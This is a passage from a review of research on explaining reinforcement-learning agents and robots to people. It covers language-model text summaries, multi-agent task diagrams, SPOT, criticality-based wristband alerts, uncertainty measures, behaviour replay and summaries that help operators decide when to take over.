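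Graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning served as experts to check the summaries. They watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the generated text covered 84 per cent of the points the experts made, and the experts accepted 84 per cent of the points in the text. All three experts who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls. The comparison could underrate the summaries, because two minutes of video may not show a pattern that is real but rare, or overrate them, because experts may accept a plausible statement too easily.

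The user study compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and kept the answers of 192 people. In the first part, everyone watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight measures, and 75.5 per cent of people preferred it.

But the order of events favoured the text. People had just watched two minutes of the agent, so the clips only gave them more footage, while the text offered something new. One of the eight statements they rated was about whether the summary added insights not apparent from the video.

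In the second part, people saw only one kind of summary and matched it to one of three 20-second videos, for the short-sighted agent, one with a wider view and one that acted at random. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). This is a respectable result for the text, because its readers had to connect words to a video while the others could compare videos, but it gives no evidence that the text led to better understanding. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

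### Who does what in a team of robots

Clips are harder to follow when several robots work at once and each has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises what such teams do by the tasks they complete.

Suppose robot 1 fits a chair leg and then helps attach the seat, while robot 2 fetches the bolts and then helps with the same seat. The method joins the robots' lists of completed tasks wherever they share a task. In the resulting diagram, the leg and the bolts both come before the seat, but neither has to come before the other, because the diagram includes only the ordering supported by the robots' lists.

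For their user study, the researchers turned the diagrams into a table of robots and tasks, with a list of rules about task order. They showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and how often each occurred. Twenty people used both this format and a set of flowcharts, one for each robot. They answered six questions with each format, such as whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the tables and rules and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01), and took about the same time with both.

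Their ratings hardly reflected this improvement. Of the seven qualities they rated, including understanding and trust, only completeness scored significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04), and one such result in seven could easily be chance. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked the familiar layout of the flowcharts. *From Actions to Words*, by contrast, found a strong preference but no measurable gain in accuracy.

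A separate study with 21 people tested written answers to questions such as why two robots had not completed a task. The answers distinguished conditions that *must* hold from those that *may* need to hold. People made significantly better predictions with these answers than with answers that listed only definite conditions, and rated them higher on all seven qualities.

The results show that an explicit account of teamwork is better than separate accounts of each robot. Neither study included clips, so the results don't show whether text is better than video. The three most frequent plans may represent very little of what a large team does. In a simulated rescue mission with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so three plans would cover only three runs.

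### Describing the next few steps

The written summaries so far cover completed attempts. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) instead describes what is likely to follow from a decision the agent is about to make. Its method, SPOT, still presents a decision with its consequences, but as a written paragraph.

In the SPOT example, a policy controls the traffic lights at a junction. SPOT draws 100 actions from the policy for the current state and counts how often each one occurs. Suppose 70 keep the north–south light green, 25 switch to east–west and 5 do something else. SPOT simulates each option and repeats the process from the resulting states, to a depth of three decisions.

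SPOT then compares two paths. The expected path follows the most common action at every level, starting with the north–south light. The most plausible alternative starts with the second most common action, the switch to east–west, and follows the most common action after that. SPOT checks how quantities such as queue lengths and expected rewards change along each path, and adds up the evidence for and against the policy's choice. The operator receives a short explanation labelled TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

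The alternative is the policy's second choice, so a better action that the policy rarely takes may never appear. If the policy picks one action 99 per cent of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 100 draws will contain no alternative.

In the case study, a stationary car blocked a lane beyond the range of the junction's sensors. Two steps later, SPOT advised the operator to intervene, although the sensor readings looked normal and the policy strongly favoured its choice. Fifty steps after that, with the lane still blocked, it advised trust. Gozlan and Goldman don't compare the first decision with the same moment in a run without the accident, so the advice may have had another cause. They also don't report whether following the advice would have shortened the queues. At a real junction, the simulator would need information about the blocked lane, which the sensors could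 not detect.

No one has yet tested SPOT on people. Gozlan and Goldman plan to do so and to apply the method to a selection of critical states, which would bring it closer to a policy summary.

### Broad coverage, guessed reasons

The main advantage of text is that one page can draw on 50 attempts and describe how often something happens, which a clip of a single moment can't do. This would help viewers who mistake a rare event in a HIGHLIGHTS summary for normal behaviour.

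But the language model doesn't always include the figures that matter. Admoni and colleagues print a full summary of the door-opening agent with the wider view. Their instructions mentioned success rates as an example of what to include, and the agent failed to open the door in 7 per cent of a larger set of attempts. The summary gives no success rate. It also refers to 70 episodes, when the researchers had recorded 50. (An episode could last up to 70 steps, which is probably where the number came from.)

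A more serious mistake is the summary's conclusion that the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to detect distant objects. The agent could see every square in front of it, so the description fits the short-sighted agent better.

The reasons in such a summary are guesses, because the language model is given captions of the agent's behaviour but not its Q-values or the workings of its network. Reward decomposition can better explain a choice, since its numbers determine the choice. Yet people liked the text partly because it gave reasons. One participant praised it for explaining why the agent turned at seemingly random corners.

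Experts can agree with a summary that gives the wrong reason for an agent's behaviour. In Crafter, the summary of an agent that picked its actions at random said it was trying to make tools without understanding what they required, and was failing to learn from its mistakes. These are fair descriptions of what a viewer would see, and the experts accepted 93 per cent of the summary, the highest share for any agent. But the agent had learned nothing and had no strategy to correct, so someone who believed the summary might mistakenly try to improve the agent's understanding of tools.

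A written summary also loses any detail that the captions leave out. If the captions recorded only that a robot approached an Ethernet port and inserted the plug, the hesitant and fluid policies that Xu and colleagues compared would have the same summary, although a clip would show the difference immediately. In a simulated grid, a simple program can write accurate captions because it has access to every object's position. For a physical robot, another AI model would probably have to write them from camera images, and any mistake it made would carry over into the summary.

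Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern described in the text with clips that demonstrate it, so that readers can check the text against the behaviour. None of these studies tested that combination. The clips would need to be chosen carefully, because a system that searches for footage to illustrate a claim will usually find some. For a claim that the arm always regrasps a badly held leg, readers would also need to see any attempt in which it didn't.

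## Critical states signalled on physical robots

Someone standing next to a working robot can watch the whole task, so they don't need a clip to see what led up to a decision. But they may be looking elsewhere when the robot makes the decision, or may not realise that it matters. Several research groups have therefore built robots that signal critical states as they arise.

### When two shelves call for different movements

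In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) developed a wristband that alerts people who share control of a robot arm. The person steers with a joystick, and the arm's movement is weighted 60 per cent to the person's command and 40 per cent to the robot's assistance.

The robot has a list of possible goals, such as putting a cup on the upper or lower shelf, but is not told which one the person wants. It gives each goal $g$ a probability $b(g)$ and raises the probability of goals that fit the joystick commands. To assist, it selects the action with the highest probability-weighted average value across the goals.

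Far from the shelves, much the same forward movement suits both goals. Close to them, the arm has to go up or down. The criticality score measures how much the robot can expect to lose by not knowing the goal:

$$C(s)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,\big(Q_g(s,a_g)-Q_g(s,a_r)\big)$$

Here $a_g$ is the best action for goal $g$, $a_r$ is the robot's own choice, and $Q_g$ is the value of an action if $g$ is the true goal. The wristband alerts the person when the score passes a threshold.

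In the study, $Q_g$ was minus the squared distance between the goal and the arm's next position. Suppose the shelves are 40 cm apart, the gripper is 20 cm straight out from the midpoint between them, and each movement covers 10 cm. If both shelves are equally likely, the robot's best compromise is to go straight ahead. This leaves a squared distance of 500 to either shelf, whereas heading directly for the correct shelf would leave 334. The score is the difference, 166.

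| Distance from the shelves | Probability of the lower shelf | Robot's own movement | Criticality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 50% | Straight ahead | 40 |
| 50 cm | 50% | Straight ahead | 77 |
| 20 cm | 50% | Straight ahead | 166 |
| 20 cm | 90% | Forward and down | 53 |
| 20 cm | 100% | Directly to the lower shelf | 0 |

With a threshold of 100, the alert would come about 37 cm from the shelves. The wristband squeezes the wrist and vibrates in a pattern that suggests which kind of correction would reveal most about the goal. In this case, the top and bottom motors would alternate to indicate a correction up or down.

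Mullen and colleagues' score is high only when the robot is unsure of its goal and the uncertainty affects what it should do next. As the last row of the table shows, a robot that is certain of its goal always scores zero, even while inserting a chair leg, a state that HIGHLIGHTS would rank very highly. A robot that is certain of the wrong goal therefore gives no alert. *REALM* (2025), which uses coloured lights near a robot's gripper to ask for help, has a similar gap. The paper suggests that future versions might let people take over on their own initiative when the robot is mistakenly confident.

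### Alerts for people who look away

Mullen and colleagues tested the wristband on ten people, who had to teach the arm while playing a computer game. The game's screen was at a right angle to the robot, so nobody could watch both at once. The four tasks included placing a cup on a shelf and steering around an obstacle. In another, the robot lost what it had learned halfway through and had to be taught again.

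Everyone did all four tasks with each of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person received |
|---|---|
| Screen | The probability of each goal, and a text alert in critical states, on the same screen as the game |
| Augmented-reality headset | Paths to the likely goals, drawn over the real scene and more orange the likelier the goal |
| Wristband | An alert in critical states |
| Headset and wristband | Both the paths and the alert |

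People spent less time steering with the headset and wristband together than with any other feedback (p < 0.01). They scored higher in the game with the wristband than without it (p < 0.01), whether or not they also wore the headset. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen (p = 0.55).

The combination also led to the highest "teaching efficiency" (p < 0.01), but this partly reflects the shorter steering time. Efficiency was the robot's final probability for the correct goal divided by the time spent steering, so it rises when people steer less, even if the final probability stays the same.

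The study is good evidence that a squeeze on the wrist gets people's attention. It doesn't show that the score identifies the right moments, because nobody received alerts at random or regular times for comparison. The wristband also told participants when the robot would have trouble, whereas participants in the take-control experiments of Huang and colleagues had to know this themselves.

### Teaching an arm to assemble a chair

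Habibian and colleagues included a similar experiment in their review. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit wooden legs into a chair base. The robot had learned from only a few demonstrations and often reached for the wrong place. People could stop the arm at any time and guide it to the correct position, and the robot then retrained on the correction.

Each participant taught the robot in three ways. In the first, they only watched it work. In the second, a screen beside the robot showed a moving model of the arm, with a sphere at each position it had learned to reach. The sphere was green if the robot's confidence about that position was high and red if it was low. In the third, a headset displayed these markers over the real workspace, and a wristband inflated when the arm approached a low-confidence position.

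People who only watched misread what the robot was trying to do 35 per cent of the time. In one case, the person "corrected" the arm by moving it to the rightmost leg when it was reaching for the leftmost. Nobody made this mistake with either display. The robot's errors in reaching for and placing the legs were also smaller with the screen than with watching alone (p < 0.05), and smaller still with the headset and wristband (p < 0.001 against both other conditions).

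The people who only watched had all the context a clip could offer, and in three dimensions, but they still misread the robot more than a third of the time. Context may be a poor guide to a robot's purpose when the robot is moving to the wrong place.

The displays showed people where the arm was going and how confident the robot was. A marker on the leftmost leg shows which leg the robot is reaching for, whatever the marker's colour, so the uncertainty signal may have contributed nothing to the drop from 35 per cent to zero. A fourth condition with markers of a single colour would have settled this.

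People preferred both displays to watching alone (p < 0.05). The screen was the most popular, although the headset and wristband led to the smallest errors. Several people complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

### An uncertain state need not be critical

The red spheres marked uncertainty, which the robot's software measured by training several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points. Each network produced a position for the arm in each state, and the state counted as uncertain if the standard deviation of these positions was above 0.45.

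Suppose three networks output heights of 20, 30 and 40 cm for carrying a chair leg. The standard deviation is about 8 cm, but all three heights clear the table, so the choice hardly matters. At the insertion, the networks' outputs differ by only a millimetre or two. A threshold of 5 cm would flag the carrying but not the insertion, where an error of 1 cm could make the leg miss the hole.

| | Networks agree | Networks disagree |
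|---|---|---|
| **Choice matters little** | Carrying a leg along a familiar path | Carrying a leg across an unfamiliar part of the table |
| **Choice matters a lot** | Inserting a familiar leg | Inserting a leg of an unfamiliar shape |

Disagreement identifies the states in the right-hand column, and a gap in Q-values identifies those in the bottom row, provided the Q-values are accurate. Habibian and colleagues do not consistently distinguish the two. In their review, they cite *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) for finding states where departing from the policy would greatly reduce the reward, but in their experiment they cite it for highlighting places where the robot is unsure.

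The networks can all agree and still be wrong. If every demonstration had the legs on the left, they might all confidently predict a reach to the left even when the leg is on the right.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, measures unfamiliarity and risk separately. Its researchers point out that a task may have a "bottleneck", a familiar stage with little room for error, where the robot needs supervision even though nothing is new. They define risk as one minus the estimated probability of success, discounted for delay:

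$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Risk also differs from criticality. In the chair example at the start, the best action has a risk of 0.1 both while the arm carries the leg and at the insertion, although only the insertion is critical. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer to the original idea because it defines criticality by the effect of wrong actions on the outcome. The researchers want to show criticality values live to teams who oversee several drones or self-driving trucks, so that they know which vehicle to watch.

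A robot can also use the signals itself. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot that plugged in USB connectors used predicted risk and uncertainty to decide when to replace its planned action with a recovery movement. Using both signals led to more successes and fewer unsafe events with either of two kinds of recovery movement. The uncertainty also fell as the researchers added training data, as expected if it measures unfamiliarity. The experiments tested the robot's own corrections, not whether people would benefit from seeing both signals.

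### Replaying a mistake where it happened

A live signal does not help someone who arrives after the mistake, when the objects involved may be gone. In *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*, Han, Williams and Yanco (2022) had a real robot repeat its earlier movements in the same place while a projector marked what the robot had originally detected.

In one example, the robot had picked up a torn wood chip that it mistook for part of a gearbox. During the replay, the arm repeated the reach and a green light showed which object it had grasped. In another, the robot repeated a detour while yellow dots marked where the obstacle had been and purple arrows ran along the path.

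This is about as close as a physical robot comes to a trajectory-based explanation, but the system has no importance score, so an engineer has to decide in advance which behaviours to record.

Han and colleagues tested the replays in an experiment with 665 people, who tried to work out what had happened in three such cases from repeated movements, projections, speech or a combination. Combining all three methods worked best overall. For the detour, 60 per cent of people could infer the reason from the projections alone. Watching the robot move again took longer but led to accurate answers. The results for trust and workload were inconclusive.

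The experiment compared only kinds of replay, so it can't show whether a replay is better than an ordinary video of the original event, which would also include the missing objects. A video would also avoid positioning errors. In a replay, the robot's wheels could end up a few centimetres from their original position, far enough for the gripper to hover over the wrong section of a tray. Someone watching might then blame the robot for a mistake it didn't make originally.

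### Preparing people before the robot starts

Alerts work only if the robot's software detects the problem. Otherwise, the person has to notice it, possibly within a second or two. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, argue that it may not be feasible to explain each state as it arises and expect an immediate decision. They propose showing people a summary of the agent's behaviour beforehand, so that they already know where it will need help.

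*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) offers some support for this. Novices who supervised a robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. A more experienced participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is reasonable when a robot is stationary, but an arm pushing in a chair leg at a tilt could break the leg in that time.

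Menkes and colleagues describe a task in which a person can take over for a fixed number of steps, at a cost. The best summary is the one that leads to the most worthwhile takeovers. They propose three ways of scoring summaries and tested one of them on people:

1. They record many stretches of the agent's behaviour and pick a small set as a candidate summary.
2. They train a simple program to imitate the agent, using only that set.
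3. They check how much probability the program gives to the agent's real actions in situations outside the set. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities.
4. A genetic algorithm combines parts of high-scoring sets and repeats the process.

Suppose a car drives well in three lanes and badly in the fourth, and the check uses one situation from each lane. With a summary that includes the bad lane, the program might give the car's real actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for a score of −0.26. If the summary leaves that lane out, the last probability might be 0.1, which would lower the score to −0.74.

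The study used a similar simulated car that drove competently except in the leftmost lane, where it either only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants watched a high-scoring or low-scoring summary of five episodes. They then saw ten pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Only five of the pairs had a correct answer, and participants who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on those (p = 0.02).

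So a good summary can help people decide when to take over, at least compared with a bad one. The study had no group without a summary and no group with HIGHLIGHTS clips. It also paused the scenes, so it did not test decisions under time pressure, which were the original reason for proposing summaries.

The score the researchers tested also fits their own argument poorly, because it counts every situation equally, while they see no need for a summary to cover empty roads. Another difficulty, found in a pilot study, was that people who saw a collision in a summary tended to match that agent with other collision scenes, regardless of its speed or choice of lane.

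### Recent experiments with real robots

No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested trajectory summaries of a physical robot. In *MILE* (2025), ten people watched three trajectories of a real robot's policy before deciding when to take over, but the trajectories were there to introduce the robot's abilities, and the experiment did not test them. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of a robot's route on 24 people in virtual reality, but the display highlighted objects that had influenced the robot, not moments along the route.

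Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) come closest in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. They asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm that carried a mug across a table but had not properly learned requirements such as keeping away from a laptop. Before giving new demonstrations, people either received no guidance, watched the arm carry out a whole movement, or read which feature the robot was uncertain about.

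Watching the movement did not lead to better corrections than no guidance (p = 0.966), and people who watched it often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn. Naming the feature led to significantly better results than either (p < 0.001). Much of this advantage came from the learning software, which gave the named feature extra weight. When the software used the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

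Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the movement, and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said that seeing the robot's chosen path made its flaws easier to find. The movement was what the robot would do next, and nobody had selected it to expose the fault. A clip in which the mug passed over the laptop might have worked much better.

Physical robots also make it harder to measure what people understand. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), an arm moved in a way meant to reveal which of two objects it was heading for. In simulation, the researchers paused the task halfway to ask people what they thought the robot was doing. They skipped these questions when 15 people used the real arm, because stopping it mid-movement would have disrupted the task and put participants at risk. Studies of advance summaries could largely avoid this problem by asking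 for people's predictions before the arm starts moving.
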